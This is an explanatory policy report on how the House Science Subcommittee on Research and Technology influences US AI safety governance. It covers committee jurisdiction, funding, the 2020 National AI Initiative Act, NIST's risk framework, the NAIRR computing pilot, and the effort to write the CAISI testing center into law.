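# How the House Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology Has Shaped US AI Safety Governance

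## What can the subcommittee do about AI safety?

The Subcommittee on Research and Technology is one of five subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It oversees three bodies that shape federal work on artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurements and technical standards, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Haley Stevens of Michigan was its ranking member, the senior Democrat. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chaired the full committee, with Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, as ranking member.

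Of the three, NIST matters most for AI safety. It is a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. Its scientists develop ways to measure things and help industry agree on standards, but they do not license products or fine anyone. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time).

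Subcommittee members can draft legislation that gives NIST duties and question the officials responsible for them, but they have to persuade others in Congress and the executive branch to pass the legislation, fund it and carry it out. Neither the subcommittee nor NIST, which it oversees, can order an AI company to do anything.

### What falls inside its jurisdiction

Rule X of the House of Representatives' standing rules divides bills among committees by subject. The House Science Committee's share includes NIST, the NSF and non-military research generally. House Democrats' *Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* describes the committee's jurisdiction over NIST, the NSF and the White House science office as exclusive. The committee's *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* for the 119th Congress (2025–26) assign those three bodies to the Research and Technology Subcommittee,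 along with computing, technical standards and cybersecurity standards.

That adopted text does not mention artificial intelligence by name, but the House Science Committee's *Jurisdiction and Rules* page lists it under emerging technology policy. The difference probably matters little, since computing and standards cover most of what the members would want to do about AI.

The gaps in the subcommittee's jurisdiction matter more than the areas it covers. The House assigns consumer protection, and interstate and foreign commerce generally, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, so a bill telling AI developers what they must do before selling a product would normally go there. The Committee on Appropriations handles spending, and Armed Services handles defense. Even within the Science Committee, the Energy Subcommittee has jurisdiction over the Energy Department's laboratories, which have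 some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The subcommittee's list of subjects includes "regulatory and other legal and governmental policies" related to technological development, but this phrase is a better basis for hearings than for legislation. The subcommittee can act only on bills that reach the full House Science Committee, whose own list under Rule X contains no general power over company conduct. The committee's *117th Congress Oversight Plan* (2021) cites a separate House rule that gives the full committee "special oversight functions" beyond its legislative jurisdiction.

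The chair of the full committee also holds much of the procedural power. Babin decided whether a bill went to Obernolte's subcommittee or stayed with the full committee, and Obernolte needed Babin's agreement to set meeting dates. The subcommittee may hold hearings, amend bills and report them to the full committee, and it may conduct general oversight on its own authority. The full committee chair must approve any investigation in the committee's name, and only that chair can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony.

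### Permission to spend is not money

Congress funds most science programs in two stages. First it passes an authorization, a law that creates a program or sets its duties and may suggest a spending level. Then it passes an appropriation, which provides the money. The science committees write authorizations, but a different committee writes appropriations, so a member can get a new NIST program passed into law and still see it start with no staff.

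Even large laws can authorize programs without funding them. The American Institute of Physics has reported on programs that the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and research, authorized but did not itself fund. At a subcommittee hearing in January 2026, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sits on both the Science and Appropriations committees, said that policies and statements need money behind them.

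Appropriating money does not guarantee that agencies will spend it. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) reports that Congress mostly rejected President Trump's proposed deep cuts to science agencies, but outside analysts found signs that several agencies were withholding money anyway. Lofgren wants to write laws that are "more prescriptive" about how agencies spend. An authorizing committee can do that, but such laws work only if the administration obeys them.

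### How a bill becomes law, and why small ones ride with defense

The USA Act, a 2026 bill on American participation in international standards for AI and other technologies, illustrates the early steps of the legislative process. A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker of the House refers it to the committee that handles its subject. If the bill covers several subjects, the Speaker may refer it to several committees, and it can stall in any of them. The chair of the full committee then decides whether to send it to a subcommittee. A hearing may follow, where members question witnesses but do not amend the bill.

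Members amend a bill and vote on it at a meeting called a markup. Committee staff must publish the text at least 48 hours ahead, and a majority of members must be present to send the bill onward. House Science Committee Republicans' *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists the USA Act among four bills on the agenda for July 21, 2026, along with measures on earthquakes, geothermal power and engineering biology. This was a meeting of the full committee, where most AI bills in the subcommittee's field get their decisive committee vote. That is one reason to be careful about crediting the subcommittee with them.

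After markup, the bill must pass the full House and then the Senate, where a different committee has usually been working on its own version. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it. If they haven't done so by the end of the two-year Congress, the bill expires and its sponsor has to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Few small technical bills get that far on their own. Floor time is scarce, especially in the Senate, and leaders rarely use it for a standards bill that has little opposition and that few voters have heard of. Members can get around this by attaching measures to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress treats as a bill that has to pass. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law this way, as part of the defense act for fiscal 2021. But this route gives the subcommittee less control, because the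 Armed Services committees manage the defense bill and their leaders help decide what stays in when the two chambers reconcile their versions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the fiscal 2027 texts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee.

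### Why the product is usually a voluntary standard

Together, these rules make a standards-first approach close to the default. This approach governs AI through voluntary standards, guidance and testing before or instead of binding rules. For example, a member of the subcommittee may want developers to disclose how they tested a model. A bill that requires disclosure would probably go to Energy and Commerce, where that member may have no seat, but a bill that directs NIST to develop a disclosure format that companies may adopt would stay with the Science Committee.

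The READ AI Models Act, which Obernolte introduced with Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, fits the second pattern. It would have NIST bring interested parties together to agree on standard documents describing a model's safety, performance and risks. McBride compares the documents to nutrition labels, but they would be voluntary, whereas nutrition labels are compulsory in the United States.

Many members prefer voluntary standards, so jurisdiction only partly explains the subcommittee's reliance on them. Babin speaks warmly of NIST's "nonregulatory standards", and Obernolte wants federal testers to build tools for evaluating models that existing regulators can use in their own sectors, so that the agencies for drugs or aircraft do not each have to invent their own. On that view, voluntary standards come first, and regulators elsewhere make compliance compulsory. Still, jurisdiction seems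 to have a strong influence, since Democrats ran the House when Congress passed the 2020 AI law, and that law also asked NIST for voluntary guidance.

### What oversight obtained on January 14, 2026

The subcommittee can question the executive branch without waiting for the Senate or the appropriators. On January 14, 2026, its members questioned a single witness, White House science office director Michael Kratsios, about the AI Action Plan, which the administration released in July 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press, contains the whole exchange. The hearing is a fair example of what members can and cannot get from a witness this way.

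Obernolte, the chairman and a member of the president's party, praised CAISI and asked Kratsios whether Congress should write it into law. The Trump administration had turned the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and Obernolte thought it unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand new agency" for work that needs continuity. Kratsios called the center a very important part of the AI agenda, praised its change of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, and said it should concentrate on what NIST does well, but he did not endorse writing it into law.

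Stevens pressed Kratsios on NIST's resources. Her prepared text, *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (Stevens, 2026), put the president's proposed cut for fiscal 2026 at $325 million and more than 500 jobs in the agency's laboratory program. She then asked him to commit that NIST's manufacturing programs would be central to the national manufacturing strategy, which his office was helping to update. Kratsios replied that Commerce ran the program she had in mind and that he would love to continue the conversation with the secretary there.

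He gave versions of this answer several times. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked why NIST had dismissed more than 400 people, Kratsios said he was not familiar with those particular firings. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina got much the same reply about a canceled $285 million semiconductor institute in her district. These answers may have been partly evasive, but they also reflect how the government is organized, since Kratsios coordinates policy while the Commerce Department runs NIST. Nobody from Commerce testified at the hearing.

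Lofgren asked instead about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been generating sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children, and federal agencies could use it under a deal made the previous September. Lofgren asked Kratsios whether he had helped arrange the deal, whether it was still active, and whether he had briefed the president or spoken to the Justice Department. Kratsios said he took no part in procurement, pointed to a White House budget office memo on responsible use, and said agencies should remove employees who misuse such tools. He did not say whether agencies were still using Grok or whether he had raised the matter with anyone.

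The hearing was more informative about frontier models, though hardly reassuring to members worried about them. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers should plan for AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios favored paying for research on the problem and warned that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. He complained to McBride of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models", and said NIST would do more good by developing ways to measure the specialized models that hospitals, banks and farms will use. It is useful to have this substantive disagreement about the purpose of government testing on the record. But the members got no deadline and no promise about CAISI, NIST's staff or Grok.

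Lofgren told the hearing that she would send a letter opening an investigation into Grok, and invited Republicans to sign it. As a member of the minority, she could ask for answers but could not issue a subpoena to get them. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Lofgren is seeking the committee chair. In her announcement, she called for "responsible regulations for AI" and continued investigations (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Eight days later, she told agencies, companies, and individuals tied to the committee's oversight to preserve all records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). If she becomes chair in January 2027 and the subpoena rules stay the same, she can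 compel them to produce documents, but she will not gain the Energy and Commerce Committee's jurisdiction over companies.

On February 18, 2026, Republican leaders Babin and Obernolte used another form of oversight when they asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit and research agency, to review the federal and state laws that govern AI. Their letter (House Science Committee, 2026) covers laws written for AI and older laws that might apply to it. A bipartisan House task force on AI, which Obernolte co-chaired, had recommended such a study in December 2024.

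A request like this needs no floor vote and could be useful, because legislators who do not know which laws already cover AI can easily duplicate them or leave gaps. The request is also slanted toward less regulation. The two chairmen quoted 2020 White House guidance that agencies should consider non-regulatory approaches before deciding to regulate, and House Science Committee Republicans' *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations* presents the growing number of rules as an increasingly complex framework for innovation. An inventory of laws could just as well show where no law applies. In either case, the review would inform Congress but would not settle whether to regulate.

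### Four tests of influence

Four results are better evidence of a committee's influence than the number of hearings, letters and markups, which would make almost any committee look busy. Each result still has to be compared with what would have happened without the committee.

**Laws enacted.** This measure counts only signed laws. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the January hearing that Congress had passed one of some 80 bipartisan proposals from the House task force. House Science members deserve less of the credit for a law if senators had a similar bill ready, or if the Armed Services committees would have added the same provision to the defense act.

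A law can direct NIST to publish guidance by a certain date, but NIST may do it well, late or not at all. Even when NIST carries out a task, Congress may not be the reason, because presidents also give agencies orders. At the hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, urged Kratsios to have NIST bring companies together on standards for how AI agents communicate. Kratsios answered that his team had just been discussing it, so if NIST does this, Foster's request may have made no difference.

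**Money obtained** is what Congress appropriated and the agency spent, not the amount authorized. An authorizing committee can argue for a program and give it a legal framework, but appropriators sometimes fund programs that have no current authorization and leave authorized ones unfunded. Congress rejected most of the proposed science cuts. Stevens and her colleagues may have helped by objecting publicly, but they did not write the spending bills.

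**Change in how developers handle frontier models.** This test is whether a company tested a model more thoroughly, delayed its release, restricted access or secured it better because of something the committee started. It is the most important test for AI safety and the hardest to pass. Companies also respond to presidents, state laws, customers and their own staff, so a developer that follows a NIST document might have taken the same precautions without it. A committee can also do well on the first three tests and fail this one, if NIST produces a good standard on time and with adequate funding but the developers of the most capable models don't change their practices.

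## What did the 2020 AI law and its offshoots achieve?

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the NAII Act) is the best evidence that the House Science Committee can shape federal AI policy. It led to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that state laws and companies now cite. It also led to a plan for shared research computing that two administrations have carried forward. But the Research and Technology Subcommittee had only a small recorded role in the law, and there is little evidence on whether the framework has made any AI system safer.

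### From a committee bill to the defense act

Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who then chaired the full committee, introduced the House's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* as H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020. The introduced version had five cosponsors, including Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican.

Industry supported the bill. House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists endorsements from Amazon Web Services, IBM and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. The software company Workday specifically praised the voluntary risk framework. A bill that imposed duties on these companies would probably have attracted fewer endorsements.

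H.R. 6216 never became law on its own. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat on both the Science and Armed Services committees, offered an amendment based on it when Armed Services marked up the annual defense bill (House Science Committee, 2020). The House passed the bill in July 2020. The Senate's version had no equivalent AI text, so negotiators could easily have dropped the House's language.

The negotiators kept it, with modest changes. According to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020), they loosened a requirement for ethics statements in research proposals and removed some language on "voluntary standards". The association guessed that senators might be planning their own standards bill. The final law still allows NIST to support voluntary standards, so the cut made little practical difference.

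President Trump vetoed the defense bill over disputes about internet companies' legal protections and the names of military bases, not over AI. Congress completed its override on January 1, 2021, and the NAII Act became part of Public Law 116-283.

### What the subcommittee contributed

The House Science Committee's *Report of Activities of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2021) gives a short history of H.R. 6216 that includes one subcommittee hearing. On September 24, 2019, the subcommittee, then chaired by Haley Stevens, heard testimony on AI and the future of work. The four witnesses came mainly from labor economics, recruitment and education. The part of the law that most clearly reflects the hearing required NSF to commission a National Academies study of AI's effects on the workforce.

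The full committee had held a hearing more relevant to AI safety three months earlier. Its members examined bias and vulnerabilities in AI systems and asked how federal research and standards could encourage responsible design. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified.

The same history records no markup of H.R. 6216 by the subcommittee or the full committee, so the decisive committee vote seems to have taken place in the Armed Services Committee. Science Committee members had seats in the House-Senate negotiations over the AI provisions, but they represented the full committee rather than the subcommittee.

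Subcommittee members had nonetheless been working on the subject for some time. In June 2018 they held a joint hearing with the Energy Subcommittee, recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In April 2019 Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat on the subcommittee, introduced the *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act* (2019), which also proposed a coordinated federal AI initiative. He later co-sponsored H.R. 6216 and was its only original sponsor from the subcommittee, apart from Johnson and Lucas, whose positions made them members of every subcommittee.

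The subcommittee helped lay the groundwork for the law, but the public record contains little evidence that it shaped the text or helped pass it. Outside researchers may have contributed as much. The Computing Research Association described the law as the result of more than two years' work to write an AI research roadmap and turn it into legislation.

### What the law ordered

Nearly all of the law's instructions are for the government. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, contains the text. The main instructions were these:

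- The White House science office had to set up a National AI Initiative Office and an interagency committee. The committee had two years to write a strategic plan for federal AI research.
- The Commerce Secretary had to appoint an advisory committee. Its subjects include whether the initiative adequately addresses safety, and "progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most tasks.
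- NSF had to create a network of AI research institutes, but only if appropriators provided the money.
- NSF also had to form a 12-member task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers shared computing and data. This came from a separate bill that Congress placed in the same defense act, as FedScoop's *Nearing passage, the NDAA is full of AI and cyber policy changes* describes.
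- NIST had two years to work on a voluntary risk framework, and one year to develop best practices for documenting the data used to train AI systems.

The law authorized, but did not appropriate, five years of funding for AI research: almost $4.8 billion at NSF, $1.15 billion at the Energy Department and about $390 million at NIST. NIST's annual authorization rises from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, the last year covered. The initiative expires at the start of 2031, ten years after enactment.

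Some of the work predated the law. NSF announced its first AI institutes in August 2020, months before the law passed. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists a 2019 executive order that required the agency to plan federal work on AI standards. In these areas, the law gave existing programs a firmer legal basis. The risk framework can be credited to the law more directly, since NIST itself traces it to the NAII Act.

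### How the risk framework works

The U.S. Code provision is mild. NIST's director "shall work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, in collaboration with other public and private organizations. The framework must provide methods for developing AI systems, assessing whether they are trustworthy, and reducing their risks. It must also define terms such as safety, robustness and fairness, and may not require anyone to use a particular product. NIST published the framework in January 2023, within weeks of the deadline.

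The AI RMF groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, suppose a hospital is considering software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

To *govern* the risk, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off. To *map* it, staff write down how nurses will use the warnings and whom a missed case or false alarm could harm. To *measure* it, they run the software on past records and check whether it misses more cases in some patient groups than in others. To *manage* it, they decide how to act on the results, such as by starting with one ward, having a nurse confirm every warning, and agreeing in advance on when to withdraw the software.

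This is sensible advice, and a hospital that followed it would probably catch some problems it would otherwise have missed. But the framework does not specify how many missed cases are too many or which test the hospital should run, so two hospitals could both follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

The House task force on AI, which Obernolte led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, made a similar criticism in its 2024 report. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* quotes the report as saying that the AI RMF "only sets the theoretical baseline" and is not a standards document. The members called their report "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress", according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*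 (2024).

The task force recommended that Congress support more voluntary guidance from NIST, such as a "profile" for particular federal systems, but did not conclude that the framework should become compulsory. A profile adapts the framework to one setting and to how much risk the user will tolerate. NIST said in 2026 that it was developing one for AI in critical infrastructure.

Profiles should help hospitals and power companies more than frontier model developers. A hospital can check software against thousands of past patients whose outcomes it knows. A frontier developer has no such record for abilities that no earlier model had. NIST also finished the framework before AI agents were widely used.

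### Who uses it, and does it reduce risk?

Some states have given the framework legal weight. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, required companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to run a risk management program, and made the AI RMF one benchmark for judging whether the program is reasonable. Texas's House Bill 149 of 2025 offers companies a defense if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework. Companies also use the framework in their own reporting. Microsoft, for example, organized much of its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* around the four functions.

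Congress left the guidance optional, but it has still been influential. The state provisions matter most, because they give companies a legal reason to adopt it.

Citations are still weak evidence of safety. A company can arrange a report under the framework's four headings without changing how it tests or releases a product. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, called the framework the "gold standard" in 2023, but her department had published it. A comparison of failures at organizations that adopted the AI RMF and at similar organizations that did not would be better evidence. Such a comparison is hard to make because adopters do not have to report that they use the framework or what happened when they used it.

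Federal agencies would be a good place to start collecting such evidence. Since 2023, members of both parties have wanted agencies to use the framework. That year, Lieu, Stevens and Zoe Lofgren asked the White House budget office to consider requiring the framework for agencies and their vendors, according to FedScoop's *House Dems call on White House to make agencies adopt NIST AI*. Lucas, who by then chaired the full committee, had raised the same idea in May, and Republican staff were drafting a bill.

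In 2026 Lieu was still trying to pass one, with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat. The stated purpose of their *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* is to require agencies to use the AI RMF, but under its text NIST would first write standards consistent with the framework, including minimum requirements, for AI that agencies or their contractors operate. NIST would send each standard it judged ready for wide use to the Commerce Secretary, who can make computer standards binding on agencies. National security systems would be exempt.

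The bill would also make NIST evaluate how well agencies carry out the standards and whether the standards are sufficient. This may be its most useful provision, because it could produce some of the missing evidence on whether the guidance works. The bill would affect AI developers only through their government business. The House referred it to the Science Committee, which could use it to make its own 2020 guidance firmer without needing power over private companies.

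### Shared computing, from task force to pilot

The 2020 law ordered a plan for NAIRR, not the resource itself. The task force, with four members each from government, universities and private organizations, had to work out who should run the resource, how to pay for it, and how to protect security, privacy and civil rights. Its final report, in January 2023, proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years.

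The program began under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, not an act of Congress. The order told NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and NSF did so in January 2024 with help from 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, by its own count. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud computing credits. The companies valued these products themselves, so the cost to them may have been lower.

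The NAIRR pilot outlasted the order that created it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but his administration's AI Action Plan that July recommended building a lasting operation for NAIRR. The NAII Act deserves part of the credit for the pilot because its task force supplied the detailed plan that Biden's order drew on, though the plan might not have been carried out without the order.

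By September 2026 the NAIRR pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF, up from about 490 in an earlier count that FedScoop reported. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (Government Executive, 2026). NSF has chosen the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the new NAIRR Operations Center in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026).

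NSF offered a single, modest award of $35 million for the operations center, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice of the competition. That is less than 2% of what the task force proposed for the whole resource, though the center coordinates computing and supports users, and other institutions supply most of the machines.

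"Permanent" also means only that NSF intends to continue NAIRR. A later administration could reverse that decision, so supporters want to establish NAIRR in law through the CREATE AI Act. The full committee approved the bill 29–0 in June 2026, according to the House Science Committee. Members adopted by voice vote a replacement text offered by Obernolte, the subcommittee's chairman.

The unanimous vote is a limited advance. The full committee had already approved an earlier CREATE AI Act by voice vote in September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024), and that bill died at the end of the Congress, so disagreement within the committee was evidently not what stopped it. The new bill will also expire unless both chambers pass it by early January 2027, and even then appropriators would have to fund it.

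### How much of NAIRR's work concerns safety?

Safety projects are probably a minority of those the NAIRR pilot supports, although NSF's headline totals do not count them separately. The 2020 law defines NAIRR as a resource for researchers and students "across scientific fields" and does not reserve any of it for safety research. When the pilot began, NSF named safe and trustworthy AI as an early priority, alongside uses of AI in health care and environmental work.

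NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a mixture of projects. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used a NAIRR supercomputer to test the reliability and robustness of compressed language models, which are cheap enough for small organizations to run. This is plainly safety research, though on small models rather than frontier ones. Another award gave 5,000 hours of computing to expand the work of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

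Even so, the resource could matter for frontier safety. Testing large models takes computing power that few universities can afford, and without public help much of this research will stay inside the companies whose products need checking. Researchers can also use the same machines to make AI more capable, so Congress could reserve a share of NAIRR's computing time for safety work. NSF could start by publishing the share that safety projects already use.

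## Why does the government's AI testing center still lack a statute and a large budget?

CAISI exists because one administration created it and the next decided to keep it. Congress has funded it since fiscal 2024 but has never passed a law establishing it. The full House Science Committee approved such a bill in 2024 and again in 2026, with no recorded opposition. Supporters then struggled to get time on the House floor, a place in a larger bill, and money, none of which the committee controls.

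### An institute created without Congress

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023, after President Biden's October order on AI. Creating the institute by executive action was fast but left it vulnerable to a change of president. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that his platform's promise to repeal Biden's order had put the institute's future in doubt.

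Members of the full committee had already tried to make the center permanent. On September 11, 2024, they approved H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, by voice vote along with eight other AI bills. It would have established by law a center to research the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems. Obernolte and Lieu sponsored the bill, and Lofgren cosponsored it. Frank Lucas, then the committee's chairman, told members that the nine bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to Hendrix's transcript. The subcommittee's chairman at the time was Mike Collins of Georgia, Obernolte's predecessor, whose own bill that day was about helping small businesses use AI.

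Industry backed the idea. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and eight other organizations.

After the September vote, Congress had less than four months to pass the bill before it expired. NOTUS found members of both parties in both chambers optimistic about its chances, especially Republicans. The most likely route was the annual defense act. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were also working on a package of AI measures to attach to a must-pass bill. In December, Axios reported that they had not reached a deal and that the final defense bill included few AI provisions.

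That text left out the AI Safety Institute but included an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency. Congress was evidently willing to write an AI center into law when it belonged to the national security agencies. The civilian institute had to compete for space in a bill that other committees managed, and H.R. 9497 died a few weeks later.

### A new name and the same work

The institute outlasted Biden's order, and later in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

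After the center was renamed, its staff went on testing and researching frontier models as before, according to two people familiar with the center cited in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The staff include Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is now CAISI's head of AI safety.

Three events in the spring of 2026, in which Congress had no say, showed how much the center depends on the White House's goodwill. In April the White House removed the center's new leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted from its website a section about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments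 of models.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on June 18, 2026. Babin and the Democrat Valerie Foushee were among the four original cosponsors. The full committee approved the bill 29–0 on June 25.

The bill would write the center into the 2020 AI law, keep it at NIST, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials.

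Testing would remain voluntary under the bill. A developer could sign an agreement that lets CAISI evaluate its models, in classified settings if necessary, for risks to national or economic security. These risks include models helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could also refuse without penalty, because the bill gives CAISI's director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

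Whatever a company shared would stay confidential unless the company agreed to disclose it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it concerned. This should make companies more candid, but if a developer gave CAISI evidence that a model was dangerous, CAISI could not pass it to a regulator for use against that developer.

The center would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would have to assess whether developers adopt those standards and what stops them, which could supply some of the adoption evidence that the AI RMF lacks. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

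The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the replacement text that Obernolte offered at the markup, provides that the Commerce Secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce agency or into an agency of its own within the department. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but a secretary who wanted to avoid a debate over where CAISI belongs could choose not to commission it. Transformer's sources said that some members had discussed moving the center to another department, such as Energy or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

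Obernolte's replacement text changed the description of which AI systems the center would test, although the committee's record calls the revisions "conforming and technical changes". The earlier draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the center to define and test "covered frontier systems". The replacement refers instead to AI systems "with national or economic security implications", which could include a small, specialized biology model that a frontier-based definition might exclude. But it makes the center's focus on frontier models less certain, since the director, working with other agencies, would decide what the phrase covers.

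Members then adopted three amendments by voice vote, which the House Science Committee summarizes in a line each:

- Bill Foster's provides for standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.
- Foushee's adds research on explainability and interpretability, the effort to work out why a model produces the outputs it does.
- George Whitesides's has CAISI assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones.

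Foster and Whitesides had raised agents and self-improving AI with Michael Kratsios at the subcommittee's hearing in January. These subjects reappeared in a bill five months later, though the two members might have drafted the same amendments without the hearing. Foushee withdrew another amendment, on child safety assessments.

Transformer argues that a statute would help protect CAISI from political interference and attract staff who want stability. H.R. 9363 would provide only part of that protection. It would stop a president from abolishing the center by order, at least until the law expired five years after enactment, but it would have prevented few of the events of spring 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no special protection against dismissal and could choose whether to publish evaluations. If members want the center to be independent as well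 as permanent, they could require it to publish a summary of each major evaluation and require the secretary to tell Congress why a director has left.

### Why the budget is still small

Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. That matches what it received in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, even though models have become much more capable.

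Transformer puts the money available this year at about $15 million. The rest comes from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which mostly helps agencies upgrade old computer systems. A loan is a poor way to pay for a permanent testing staff because the money runs out and the center may have to repay it.

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. At the markup, Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that he then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. The bill also lets the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to lift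 that cap on hiring. Babin said he favored more money but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill".

Transformer reports instead that a House procedural rule stops bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI, and that this rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But the full committee's record and the Democratic minority's list, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, both show the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn, and Roll Call quotes Obernolte speaking about it.

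The official record is better evidence of what happened at the markup than Transformer's sources, but the sources may still be right about the funding ceiling. That would explain why a chairman who supported more money was worried about the bill's progress. The $20 million figure was already in the June 16 draft, so the sponsors had settled on it before the markup.

If there is such a ceiling, appropriators decide both how much the center gets and how much the authorizing committee may suggest. Even so, the missing authorization does not explain the $10 million figure, because appropriators have funded CAISI for three years without a statute and could have given it $20 million or $50 million in the same way.

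Congress was more generous to NIST as a whole. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the agency received $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, about $392 million more than the year before and nearly half a billion more than the president had requested. President Trump signed the spending bill on January 23 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The bill required NIST to spend at least $55 million on its existing research into measuring AI, but capped CAISI's funding at $10 million.

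So responsibility for the center's condition is divided:

- The administration proposed cutting NIST's budget, dismissed hundreds of its staff and removed CAISI's director. Congress can reject a proposed cut, but a restored budget does not quickly bring back experienced people.
- Appropriators in both chambers kept CAISI at $10 million. The subcommittee had no vote on this.
- The authorizing committee wrote a bill with a low figure and sent it to the House late. The sponsors may have had little choice about the figure, but Babin and Obernolte had more control over the timing.

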